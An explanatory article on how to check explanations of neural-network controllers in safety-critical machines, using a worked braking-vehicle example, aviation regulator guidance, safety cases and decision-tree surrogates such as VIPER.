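# Validating explanations of learned controllers in safety-critical systems

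## Learned controllers, explanations and safe regions

A learned controller is a rule for choosing actions from measurements. Engineers fit the rule to data or train it by trial and error instead of writing it by hand. The controller is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by links with adjustable numbers, called weights. Together, the units can approximate very complicated functions. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) list autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems among the areas where such controllers have become more common, in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

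The weights determine everything a learned controller does, but nobody can read them. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls it intractable to trace each parameter through a whole network, which leaves even experts unable to say why the network chose a particular action. People who have to approve or ride in the machine therefore ask for an explanation, a simpler account from which a person can say what the controller does or why. It may be a readable rule that imitates the network, a statement of the controller's objective, or an interpretation of its internal signals. Any of these can be wrong, so someone has to check it. For many machines, they can check it against a known limit, a boundary of safe operation that physics or measurement has already established independently of the controller. For example, a car with given brakes and a given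 speed needs a certain distance to stop, whatever is steering it.

The obvious alternative is to run the machine and count accidents. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and asked for a rate a thousand times lower. They calculated that demonstrating this at 30 miles per hour would take about 30 billion miles, and argued that the count restarts after any change to the planning software. The restart requirement deserves some suspicion because all three worked at Mobileye and were arguing for a rival method. The basic arithmetic is sound, since rare events take very long exposure to show up.

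### Plant, controller and closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with the actions to come, suffices to predict what it will do next. The action (engineers also say "input") is whatever the controller can set, such as brake force or motor current. In discrete time steps,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the action and $f$ the dynamics of the plant. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, add a third argument to $f$ for random disturbances. They also point out that engineers often know $f$ only in part: a robot may carry a load whose mass nobody has given it in advance.

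A controller is a function $\pi$ from states to actions, which machine-learning researchers call a policy. Substituting it into the plant's equation gives the closed loop, controller and plant running together:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)).$$

Each action a controller takes changes the state it must respond to next, so acting slightly late at one step leaves it in a worse situation at the next. Putting the same network, with the same weights, in a heavier vehicle creates a different closed loop with different behaviour. Real controllers also rely on measurements of the state, which can be inaccurate.

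### Training by imitation and by reinforcement

Imitation learning starts from recordings of a person, or an existing controller, doing the task well. Each recording supplies pairs of a state $x_i$ and the action $u_i$ that the expert took there. A training program then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to bring the network's actions close to the expert's, for instance by minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert \pi_\theta(x_i) - u_i \rVert^2 .$$

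The sum runs only over states that the expert visited, which is the method's weakness. A driver who always brakes early leaves no examples of a gap that is nearly too short. If small errors bring the loop into such a state, the network has no training examples of what to do there.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The controller acts, often in a simulator, and after each action a reward function returns a number. In the standard set-up that Qing and colleagues describe, training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

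$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}\right],$$

where $r_{t+i}$ is the reward $i$ steps ahead and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Some methods estimate an action-value function $Q(s,a)$: the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The controller then picks the action with the highest value, which is practical when there are few actions to choose from. For a continuous quantity such as brake force, other methods adjust the policy directly, often with a learned value function beside it as a "critic".

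Learned controllers are usually trained to be safe through the reward, which enforces safety only weakly. Suppose the reward subtracts 100 points for a collision and one point for every second of the trip. Ignoring discounting, one collision in a thousand trips lowers the average reward by 0.1 point per trip. Braking late enough to cause that collision rate still increases the average reward if it saves more than a tenth of a second per trip. Brunke and colleagues place such penalties on the lowest of three levels of safety, where training only encourages the controller to satisfy a constraint. At the middle level the constraint holds with a stated probability, and at the highest it always holds.

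### Stability, safe regions and the operating domain

A closed loop is stable around a desired state if it stays close to that state after starting near it, and asymptotically stable if it also converges to it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) describes asymptotic stability as an ability to recover. How far the loop can stray and still recover is a separate matter, and the region of attraction answers it. This is the set of all starting states from which the loop settles at the desired state $x^*$:

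$$\mathcal{R} = \{x_0 : \lim_{t\to\infty} \phi(t, x_0) = x^*\},$$

with $\phi(t,x_0)$ for the state that the loop has reached at time $t$ after starting at $x_0$.

A closed loop that eventually settles at the desired state may still pass through a forbidden state on the way. For example, a drone that drops three metres before recovering its hover will hit the ground if it started two metres up. A safe region is a set of states from which the closed loop never reaches a forbidden state, although definitions in the literature vary. *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it as a closed, invariant part of the region of attraction that contains the desired state, where "invariant" means that a loop starting inside the set stays inside. This definition also requires the loop to settle at the desired state. To avoid forbidden states,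 it is enough for the loop to stay inside a set that contains none of them.

Both kinds of region belong to a closed loop under stated conditions, so ice on the road can shrink them, just as a change of network can. A controller's operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which people intend to use it. Road-vehicle regulators call this the "operational design domain", and the term has legal significance. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft of those rules emphasised that manufacturers must define the domain, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. In a regulatory text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, an automated driving system is by definition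 able to handle every situation that one may reasonably expect inside its domain, without further help.

### A vehicle that must stop

In a constructed example, a vehicle drives straight towards a standing obstacle and has to stop before reaching it. Its state is the gap $d$ in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second. Its maximum deceleration is $b = 6$ m/s², and the brakes take effect $\tau = 0.5$ s after the command to brake. The forbidden states are those in which no gap is left and the vehicle is still moving. The operating domain is a dry, level road and speeds up to 30 m/s (108 km/h). The learned controller is a network that takes $d$ and $v$ as inputs and determines when to brake fully.

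How late can it leave the decision? During the delay the vehicle keeps its speed and covers $v\tau$. Then the speed falls steadily from $v$ to zero, which takes $v/b$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so the vehicle covers another $v^2/(2b)$. The smallest gap at which a braking command still works is the sum:

$$d^*(v) = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Known limit $d^*(v)$ |
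|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 8.3 m | 13.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 33.3 m | 43.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 75 m | 90 m |

The formula is a special case of one that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved for a car following another car. With $v_r$ and $v_f$ for the speeds of the rear and front car and $\rho$ for the response time, their minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right]_+ ,$$

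where $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most the rear car may accelerate before it responds, $a_{\text{rear}}$ the least it will then brake, $a_{\text{front}}$ the most the front car will brake, and the bracket turns negative results into zero. A standing obstacle means $v_f = 0$. If the rear car also holds its speed during the delay, $a_{\text{accel}} = 0$ and what remains is $d^*$.

The limit of 43.3 m at 20 m/s assumes that the constructed vehicle holds its speed during its half-second delay. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later introduction to the same model, includes the response time because no vehicle could carry out the strategy without one, and takes full acceleration during that time as the worst case. If the constructed vehicle sped up at 2 m/s² during the delay, the limit would rise to 47.0 m.

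For any controller that commands full braking at $d^*(v)$ or earlier, and keeps braking, the states with $d \ge d^*(v)$ form a safe region. During the delay, the gap can shrink below $d^*(v)$ while the speed stays the same, but the vehicle is still safe because the controller has already commanded braking. Gap and speed are enough to determine whether it is too late to begin braking, but a complete state would also record when the controller gave the command.

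The vehicle can also be stable without being safe. Full braking brings its speed to zero from any starting state, but if it starts at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, its calculated stopping point is 13.3 m past the front of the obstacle, so it would collide.

### Three claims about one vehicle

An engineer studies the network and proposes the explanation that it brakes when the gap falls below two seconds of travel ($d < 2v$). There are now three different claims to consider.

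1. The explanation is true of the controller: the network really does brake at $2v$.
2. The controller respects the known limit: at every speed in the operating domain it commands full braking at a gap of at least $d^*(v)$.
3. The whole system is safe: the vehicle, with its sensors, brakes and road, never reaches a forbidden state within the operating domain.

Let the explanation be exactly true. At 10 m/s the network brakes at 20 m, well before the limit of 13.3 m. At 20 m/s it brakes at 40 m, which is 3.3 m too late, and the vehicle reaches the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. At 30 m/s it brakes at 60 m where it needed 90, and hits at 19 m/s. The two curves cross at 18 m/s, and above that speed a perfectly accurate explanation describes a controller that breaks the limit. (Cap the operating domain at 15 m/s and the same network respects the limit throughout.)

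If we replace the network with one that brakes five metres early, at $d^*(v) + 5$, and keep the explanation, the controller respects the limit at every speed but the explanation becomes false. At 30 m/s the explanation gives 60 m, while the network brakes at 95 m, so anyone who trusted the explanation would reject a sound controller.

The reverse mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the explanation is "brakes at $d^*(v) + 5$" but the network actually brakes at $2v$. The explanation looks flawless when compared with the physics, but the vehicle still hits the obstacle at 19 m/s. Comparing an explanation with a known limit provides evidence about the controller only to the extent that the explanation accurately describes the controller.

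A system can fail even when the explanation is true and the controller respects the limit. Suppose the gap sensor of the network that brakes at $d^*(v) + 5$ reads ten metres too long. At 20 m/s the network commands braking at a measured gap of 48.3 m, which matches the explanation and respects the limit. But the true gap is 38.3 m, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7.7 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate sensing errors from planning errors for this reason, since a proof about the decision does not cover the measurement behind it. Extending the operating domain to wet roads can also cause a failure. If the brakes manage only 4 m/s² there, stopping from 20 m/s takes 60 m, and a command at 48.3 m ends in a collision at 9.7 m/s. The derivation of $d^*$ was correct, but only for $b = 6$. Brunke and colleagues note more generally that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions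 and structure in the formal problem.

A system can also be safe even if its learned controller breaks the limit. This would be the case if we restored the two-second network and added a safety filter. In the form Brunke and colleagues describe, this separate device makes the smallest change to the learned command that keeps the plant inside a safe set. Here it would pass the network's commands through until the gap shrinks to a metre above $d^*(v)$, and then brake. With accurate sensors and dry brakes, the vehicle would always stop in time, though the network alone would still hit the obstacle at any speed above 18 m/s. If the filter reads the gap from the same faulty sensor, this protection is lost too.

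## What makes an explanation adequate

An engineer who knows that the constructed vehicle's network brakes at two seconds of travel can compare that rule with the stopping distance and see where it fails. A safety driver in the same vehicle at 30 m/s has no time for that comparison. She needs to know, preferably before the trip, that she must not leave the braking to the network at that speed. The rule, though true, is therefore an adequate explanation only for the engineer.

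*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) defines a complete explanation as one that a person can use to reach a given goal. The white paper comes from a French working group on certification, with members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the railway company SNCF, among others. A complete explanation needs the right amount of detail, which the paper calls precision. For example, predicting the path of a ball doesn't require general relativity. The explanation must also state the conditions under which it holds, which the paper calls scope.

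### Designer, assessor and operator

A designer usually starts from a failure, such as the two-second network hitting the obstacle in a simulated run at 25 m/s. "It braked at 50 m and needed 64.6 m" correctly describes that run, but the designer also has to know which other runs will end the same way and what change would prevent it. Similarly, Delseny and colleagues want an explanation of an accident with a fully autonomous system to identify the root cause and establish how far the failure extends, which is hard to see because a training algorithm produced the behaviour. Designers can tolerate a wrong explanation better than most people, because a repair based on it will probably fail in the next simulation, and they can look again.

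An assessor makes one decision for the controller's whole operating domain. If the assessor accepts a false explanation, the mistake may stay hidden until a vehicle crashes. The assessor therefore needs both the explanation and evidence that it is correct.

An operator who may have to take over also needs the explanation early enough to act on it. Suppose the safety driver needs 1.5 s to read a message and press the brake pedal. At 20 m/s the vehicle covers 30 m in that time, and she must press the pedal with at least 43.3 m left, so the message must appear at a gap of at least 73.3 m. The two-second network doesn't decide to brake until 40 m, so even a perfect explanation of that decision would reach her far too late.

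Delseny and colleagues list what a person taking over from the system must understand: the situation, why she has to take over, the problem the system could not solve, and the actions still open to her. They consider the model's internal logic unnecessary here and possibly harmful, since reading about it uses up the time she has. For an operator who supervises continuously and overrides decisions she disagrees with, Delseny and colleagues want the display to identify the object on the road that led to each decision. A doctor reviewing a computer's diagnosis has more time and needs the reasons behind it.

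### Five criteria

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) found in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that different groups use "explainability" and "interpretability" in different and sometimes conflicting senses. It is clearer to ask separately whether an explanation is faithful, covers the operating domain, predicts correctly under intervention, is precise enough to be refuted, and is intelligible to the user.

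Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the controller. For the braking networks, the explanation's error at speed $v$ is $|g(v) - k(v)|$, where $k(v)$ is the gap at which the network actually brakes and $g(v)$ is the gap that the explanation gives.

Coverage concerns where that error stays small. An explanation has full coverage if it holds at every speed in the operating domain, and an honest partial explanation comes with a statement of where it stops holding. Experts can easily miss a gap in coverage. Suppose a brake engineer studies recordings of the two-second network that all come from town driving at 10 to 15 m/s. She concludes that the network calculates its stopping distance and adds a five-metre margin, so that $g(v) = d^*(v) + 5$, which is how she would have designed it herself.

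| Speed | Her explanation | The network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 18.3 m | 20 m | brakes 1.7 m earlier |
| 12 m/s | 23 m | 24 m | brakes 1 m earlier |
| 15 m/s | 31.3 m | 30 m | brakes 1.3 m later |
| 20 m/s | 48.3 m | 40 m | brakes 8.3 m later |
| 30 m/s | 95 m | 60 m | brakes 35 m later |

Her explanation fits every recording to within 1.7 m, an error she could reasonably attribute to noise in the gap sensor. But at motorway speed it is wrong about the controller by 35 m, in the dangerous direction. Her expertise made the mistake more likely, because the explanation matched both the recordings and what she knew a good braking controller would do. When experts judge whether an explanation is plausible, they are partly judging how the machine ought to work.

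An explanation must meet a stricter standard to predict behaviour correctly under intervention than to fit recordings, even recordings from the whole operating domain. An intervention changes one input while holding the others fixed. Suppose a variant of the network has a third input, the local speed limit from a map, and the driver kept exactly to the limit in every recording. The explanation "brakes at $d^*(v) + 5$" fits all the recordings, but the variant has learned to compute the braking gap from the speed limit and ignores the measured speed. If someone drives it at 20 m/s where the limit is 10 m/s, it brakes at 18.3 m and hits the obstacle at 17.3 m/s. The recordings could not have revealed this because speed and limit never differed in them, but one test that deliberately made them differ would have.

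Delseny and colleagues describe a well-known example of this kind of mistake, in which an image classifier told wolves from huskies using the snow in the background.

An explanation also has to be precise enough for a test to refute it. "The network brakes when the obstacle is close for the speed" fits the two-second network, the network that brakes five metres early and nearly any other controller that brakes at all. How much precision is enough depends on the margin. If the explanation is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, then

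$$|g(v) - k(v)| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad g(v) \ge d^*(v) + \varepsilon \quad\text{together give}\quad k(v) \ge d^*(v).$$

If an explanation shows the network braking 5 m before the limit, and its error is at most 2 m, the network still brakes at least 3 m early. If the error is known only to be below 8 m, the network could be braking almost 3 m too late, so the assessor can't tell whether it meets the limit.

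Intelligibility depends on the user. A decision tree with five hundred branches might reproduce a network exactly and be useful to an engineer with a computer, but a driver could not use it. Delseny and colleagues define understanding as the ability to draw inferences about a system's behaviour without experimenting on it. This suggests testing users by giving them the explanation and asking what the controller will do in situations they have not seen. Their answers should be scored against the controller's real behaviour. If the brake engineer's colleagues all learned her rule and answered "95 m" for a speed of 30 m/s, they would have understood the explanation perfectly but would be wrong about the vehicle.

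The criteria conflict, most obviously precision with intelligibility, and which one to relax depends on the decision the explanation is meant to support. An assessor can accept a long, tedious explanation if it is faithful throughout the operating domain. For the driver, one sentence that errs on the side of caution ("do not rely on it above 15 m/s") is better than an exact curve. The designer most needs prediction under intervention, because a repair is an intervention.

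### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has drawn up requirements of this kind for machine learning in aviation. The main text is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024 as Issue 02 of the agency's Concept Paper on AI. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work in a team with one. The text is preparatory guidance and is not binding.

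EASA separates explanations by audience. Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 concern developers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The company applying for approval should identify these people, state what each group needs and document the methods that will provide it. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviours. The objectives also include engineering measures that few people would call explanation. The system should indicate its confidence in its outputs and monitor whether its inputs are still inside the operating domain, and the company should provide a way to record enough data to reconstruct an accident.

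EASA's objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover explanations for people who use the system at work, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. These explanations should be understandable, relevant, suitably detailed, timely and valid. An explanation is relevant if the user can judge from it whether the decision was appropriate. EASA prefers brief explanations in an emergency. It also counts what users learned in training as "latent explainability", which they can draw on without reading anything. A warning to the safety driver before the trip would count as latent explainability too.

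Only one of these attributes, validity, concerns whether the explanation is true. EASA outlined how a company might show that it complies with objectives EXP-11 to EXP-16, but outlined no method for EXP-17, the objective of ensuring that each explanation is valid.

Delseny and colleagues had identified this gap in 2021, when they reported that concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation of a learned model is correct were "still lacking". They suggested two possible approaches, recreating a causal model or attaching a measure of confidence to the explanation. They also listed deciding when an explanation is acceptable as an open challenge.

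Since then the demand has become more official. Validity is now an objective in a regulator's guidance, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have issued a technical specification, TS 6254, on ways to meet the explainability objectives of different groups (ISO/IEC, 2025). The methods are less settled. In 2024 EASA still described explanation as a key area of research, said its list of techniques was illustrative, and noted that they apply mainly to image recognition.

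For small controllers the 2021 finding is too gloomy. The braking network has two inputs, so a computer can compare it with an explanation at every combination of speed and gap, in steps of 0.1 m/s and 0.1 m, with about 300,000 evaluations. That is direct evidence of correctness, and it takes seconds. With ten inputs and a hundred steps for each, the grid would have $10^{20}$ points, and people have to fall back on samples. (Measured faithfulness on samples is a matter for the section on simpler substitutes.)

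EASA took its first step from guidance towards rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning (training on examples with and without given answers), according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA leaves reinforcement learning for a later extension. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to connect the specifications to existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that explanations should help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely.

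Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper followed on 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, and also covers Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). That September, EASA (2026) still presented both the amendment and Issue 03 as proposals in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

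For now, two braking networks with identical weights could fall under different guidance depending on how they were trained. The published guidance applies to a network trained by imitation learning, which counts as supervised learning, but only a proposal covers one trained by reinforcement learning. The distinction makes little sense for explanations, which describe the finished network. It makes more sense for training data, because a company can check a fixed set of recordings for missing situations before training starts, whereas a reinforcement-learning controller generates its data during training.

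### Whether opaque controllers should need explaining

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models at all. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the model, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are. Rudin recommends using only models that people can read. She also disputes the common belief that such models are less accurate, at least for data whose variables are already meaningful.

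The braking vehicle example supports her argument. "Brake at $d^*(v) + 5$" is a complete controller in one line and is better than the two-second network, so nobody should install the network and then explain it. Delseny and colleagues also accept a version of the argument, saying that if someone obtained a highly complete causal model of a network, it could well replace the network. In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls systems unsuitable for safety-critical use in aviation if nobody can understand or trace their workings.

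One reply is that a readable alternative does not always exist. Delseny and colleagues explain that engineers turn to machine learning for functions that nobody can write down, such as recognising a pedestrian. They rate linear models as easy to read but weak on complex problems with many inputs. Rudin's leading examples came from criminal justice and medicine, where the data are often just a table of a few meaningful variables. A controller that works from camera images is a harder case for her argument. Even so, her argument rightly puts the burden on a company that wants to use an opaque controller to show first that it tried a readable one.

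Her claim that a faithful explanation could replace the model also has an exception, because an explanation can be true and still leave most things out. "This network never brakes with less than $d^*(v) + 3$ metres left" may hold at every speed without determining when the network does brake, so it could not replace the network in driving the vehicle. An assessor concerned with that limit needs nothing more. Explanations of opaque models produced afterwards are easiest to defend when they are partial statements of this kind, and hardest to defend when they offer a simple account of everything the model does.

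An assessor can also rely on testing and proof instead of explanations. If someone has proved that the network commands braking in time at every speed, the assessor has little need to know why it does. EASA leans this way in requiring learning assurance first. This is its term for a controlled process of data selection, training and verification, and it regards explanation as impractical without the confidence that this process gives. But EASA also concedes that the process may not make a complex neural network transparent enough.

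That concession is important because a proof covers only the property that somebody thought to write down. A network that brakes fully whenever an obstacle is within 500 m respects the stopping limit at every speed, but it would also stop the vehicle nearly half a kilometre short of anything standing on a motorway. The proof would succeed, though one sentence explaining the network's behaviour would expose the problem. A driver also cannot learn from a proof about the network when to take over, and an investigator cannot learn from it why the vehicle crashed after its sensor failed.

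If engineers can prove that a controller respects a known limit, the proof is better evidence of this than an explanation. Explanations are necessary where a person has to act on them, and useful for finding requirements that nobody had stated. EASA sees no need for explanations to an end user at the top of its scale, where full autonomy leaves no operator, but its objectives for developers and investigators would still have a purpose there.

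### How an explanation enters a safety case

Assessors in aviation, rail and nuclear power are used to receiving evidence as a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. It consists of claims, which are statements that are either true or false, evidence, which is artefacts such as test results, and arguments, which are the reasoning that connects the two. The paper is mainly about generative AI, but the structure is older and suits a controller well.

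In the case, an explanation can help support a claim about the controller. Suppose the company claims that the network that brakes five metres early respects the limit at every speed up to 30 m/s. The argument for this claim is the inequality given earlier, which depends on three supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The limit for this vehicle is $d^*(v)$ | The derivation, with brake tests confirming 6 m/s² and 0.5 s |
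| The explanation gives a braking gap of $d^*(v) + 5$ | The written rule |
| The network's braking gap is always within 2 m of the explanation's | A comparison across the operating domain, with a reason why nothing unexpected happens between the tested points |

Without the last row, the case might look complete but would be worthless. The brake engineer could have filled in the first two rows for the two-second network in good faith. Her recordings would have supported the third row only between 10 and 15 m/s, and an assessor who asked for evidence at 30 m/s would have found the error. The case for the whole vehicle also needs branches for the sensors, the brakes and the road.

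An explanation can also be part of the system that the safety case covers. If safety depends on the driver taking over, the case has to include a claim that she will understand the explanation and act in time. Trials with drivers can provide evidence for that claim. Comparing the explanation with the network can't replace them, because even a faithful message is useless to her if it appears at 40 m, too late for her to act.

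Francis Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli set out a reusable argument for such claims in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (2020). Its main claim is that the machine learning is sufficiently interpretable for its intended use. To support it, the company has to justify the method and format of explanation and show that both suit the context, which Ward and Habli divide into time, setting and audience. For the safety driver, the time is well before the 73.3 m mark, the setting is a moving vehicle, and the audience is someone who has never seen the network's weights. The designer's context differs in all three, so the company would have to make separate arguments for the driver and the designer. A pattern like this keeps people from offering a designer's heat map to a driver. It supplies only the structure of the argument, so the company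 still has to find evidence that the explanation is true.

Safety-case authors have begun to treat explainability as a goal in its own right. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a case study of software from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the British air traffic service NATS and the University of Exeter. The project used reinforcement learning to train the software to manage aircraft in a simulation of London's area control centre.

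In all such cases, the company has to check the explanation again after retraining before it can support any claim. If the company adjusts the braking network's weights to make the ride smoother, the derivation of $d^*$ still holds and the written explanation may look as good as before, but the company compared the two using the old network.

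## Explaining a controller with a simpler substitute

The brake engineer found her rule by studying recordings and guessing. A computer can search more systematically by collecting the network's actions in many states and fitting a readable rule, tree or formula to them. The result is a substitute for the network, which the literature calls a "surrogate". People can use it to explain the network while the network still controls the machine, or they can replace the network with it, and these two uses need different evidence.

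### Trees and formulas

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Each question compares one measurement with a threshold ("is the speed below 16 m/s?"), and each path ends at a leaf that gives an action. A fitting program such as CART starts with all the recorded states in one group, tries many questions, keeps the one that best separates states with different actions, and repeats this within each new group.

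Each question tests a single measurement, so a tree divides the state space into boxes. The two-second network's boundary, $d = 2v$, is a sloping line, which a tree can only approximate in steps. Within a band of speeds $w$ m/s wide, the network's braking gap varies by $2w$ metres, so a tree that uses the middle value is wrong by up to $w$ metres. To stay within 1 m at all speeds up to 30 m/s, the tree needs 30 bands. But given the ratio $d/v$ as an extra input, a tree can reproduce the network exactly with a single question ("is $d/v$ below 2?"). The choice of inputs can therefore affect the explanation more than the fitting program does.

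Symbolic regression fits a formula to the network's outputs. A program combines the measurements and constants using operations such as addition and multiplication, keeps the expressions that best match those outputs, then varies them and tries again. A cap on the number of operations keeps the formulas short. Formulas can express slopes and curves directly, whereas a decision tree would need dozens of leaves to approximate them.

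### How VIPER builds a tree

The simplest approach is to record the network's runs and fit a decision tree to them once. As with imitating a human expert, the tree's small errors lead to states that are missing from the recordings. In those states, the tree's action depends on where its last threshold happened to fall, and the next error may well be larger.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this with an algorithm called VIPER, which repeats five steps:

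1. Run the current controller and record the states it reaches. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there.
3. Add these pairs to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training sample in which states with costly errors appear more often.
5. Fit a new tree to the sample with CART.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best, which may not be the last one. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten runs each.

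All the steps except the fourth come from an older algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that DAgger uses only the teacher's chosen action and ignores what the teacher's action-value function $Q$ reveals about the alternatives. VIPER uses that information to give each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

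where $V(s)$ is the return to expect if the network itself chooses the action in state $s$. The weight is therefore the most that one wrong action can cost.

Suppose the network that brakes five metres early is penalised 100 points for a collision and 0.1 for a needless touch of the brakes. At 20 m/s with 200 m to go, the worst possible action is a needless touch, so the weight is 0.1. With 44 m to go, waiting another tenth of a second takes the vehicle past the 43.3 m limit, so the weight is about 100. VIPER is therefore about a thousand times more likely to sample the second state than the first.

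The weighting makes the trees much smaller. To play Pong perfectly, Bastani and colleagues' tree needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), while DAgger's needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* reports that the trees are still larger than they need to be for their performance.

But weights chosen to preserve the return can make the tree a worse explanation. Suppose the teacher is the two-second network and the vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s. The vehicle will hit the obstacle whichever action is taken for the next tenth of a second, so every action leads to a return of about −100 and the weights are close to zero. VIPER will rarely sample these states, so the tree may badly misstate the gap at which the network brakes at that speed, which an assessor would need to know.

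### Agreement, return and the worst run

A claim that the substitute matches the network can refer to any of three measurements. Agreement on actions is the share of test states in which both give the same action or, for a continuous quantity such as force, the average squared difference between their actions. Closed-loop return is the reward the substitute earns when it controls the plant. Worst-case behaviour is the worst run from any starting state in the operating domain, which random test runs can easily miss.

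A substitute can agree with the network on nearly every decision and still crash. Suppose the network brakes at $d^*(v) + 5$, the substitute brakes at $2v$, and each makes a decision ten times a second. If the vehicle approaches at 20 m/s from 201 m away, they agree on 77 (95%) of the 81 decisions before the substitute brakes. The four disagreements occur between 47 m and 41 m, where only the network would brake. The substitute brakes at 39 m and hits the obstacle at 7.2 m/s.

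Bastani and colleagues constructed a case in which agreement ranks two substitutes in the wrong order. A teacher walks left along a corridor and steps down just before the end, where it collects $T$ points. A substitute that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at that last turn, and earns nothing. Another always goes right, disagrees almost everywhere, and finds a different prize worth less than one point below $T$. They also proved how disagreement and return are connected. If $\hat\pi$ is the substitute and $R$ the expected return over $T$ steps,

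$$R(\text{network}) - R(\hat\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \hat\pi}\big[V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))\big].$$

The return lost by using the substitute instead of the network is the sum of the losses from each disagreement between them, over the states the substitute reaches. The agreement rate on the network's runs doesn't measure how much return each disagreement loses, and it covers the states the network reaches, which may not be the ones the substitute reaches.

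A substitute can also earn a perfect return in tests and still fail in other situations. For a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that earned the maximum score in all 50 test runs. Bastani and colleagues then gave the tree and the game's equations to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this failure, so the tree misrepresented the network's behavior from that position.

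Agreement scores in recent work can be low. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) explained controllers with a graph instead of a tree or formula. Each node groups similar states, and arrows show the likely actions and where they lead. Each node also includes estimates of future reward and future safety violations. The controllers had to steer a simulated object to a goal without hitting obstacles. Shefin and colleagues scored the parts of the explanation separately over about 2,000 time steps and averaged the scores over five graphs per controller.

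| Controller | Actions predicted correctly | Error in risk estimate | Error in reward estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Original, under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| With AdvExRL safety policy | 34.25% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| With RRL-MF safety policy | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| Trained with SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

The errors are normalised root-mean-square errors, so lower is better. "Under attack" means an adversary forced the controller to take harmful actions. The last three rows are safer versions of the controller. According to the paper's introduction, the risk error stays below 33.5% even under attack, but only one of the five rows has an error that low.

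The graphs also identified which of two policies, one for the task and one for safety, was selecting the action, and were right 94.7% of the time for RRL-MF. Shefin and colleagues explain that the task policy took most of the actions there, so always naming the task policy would have scored well too.

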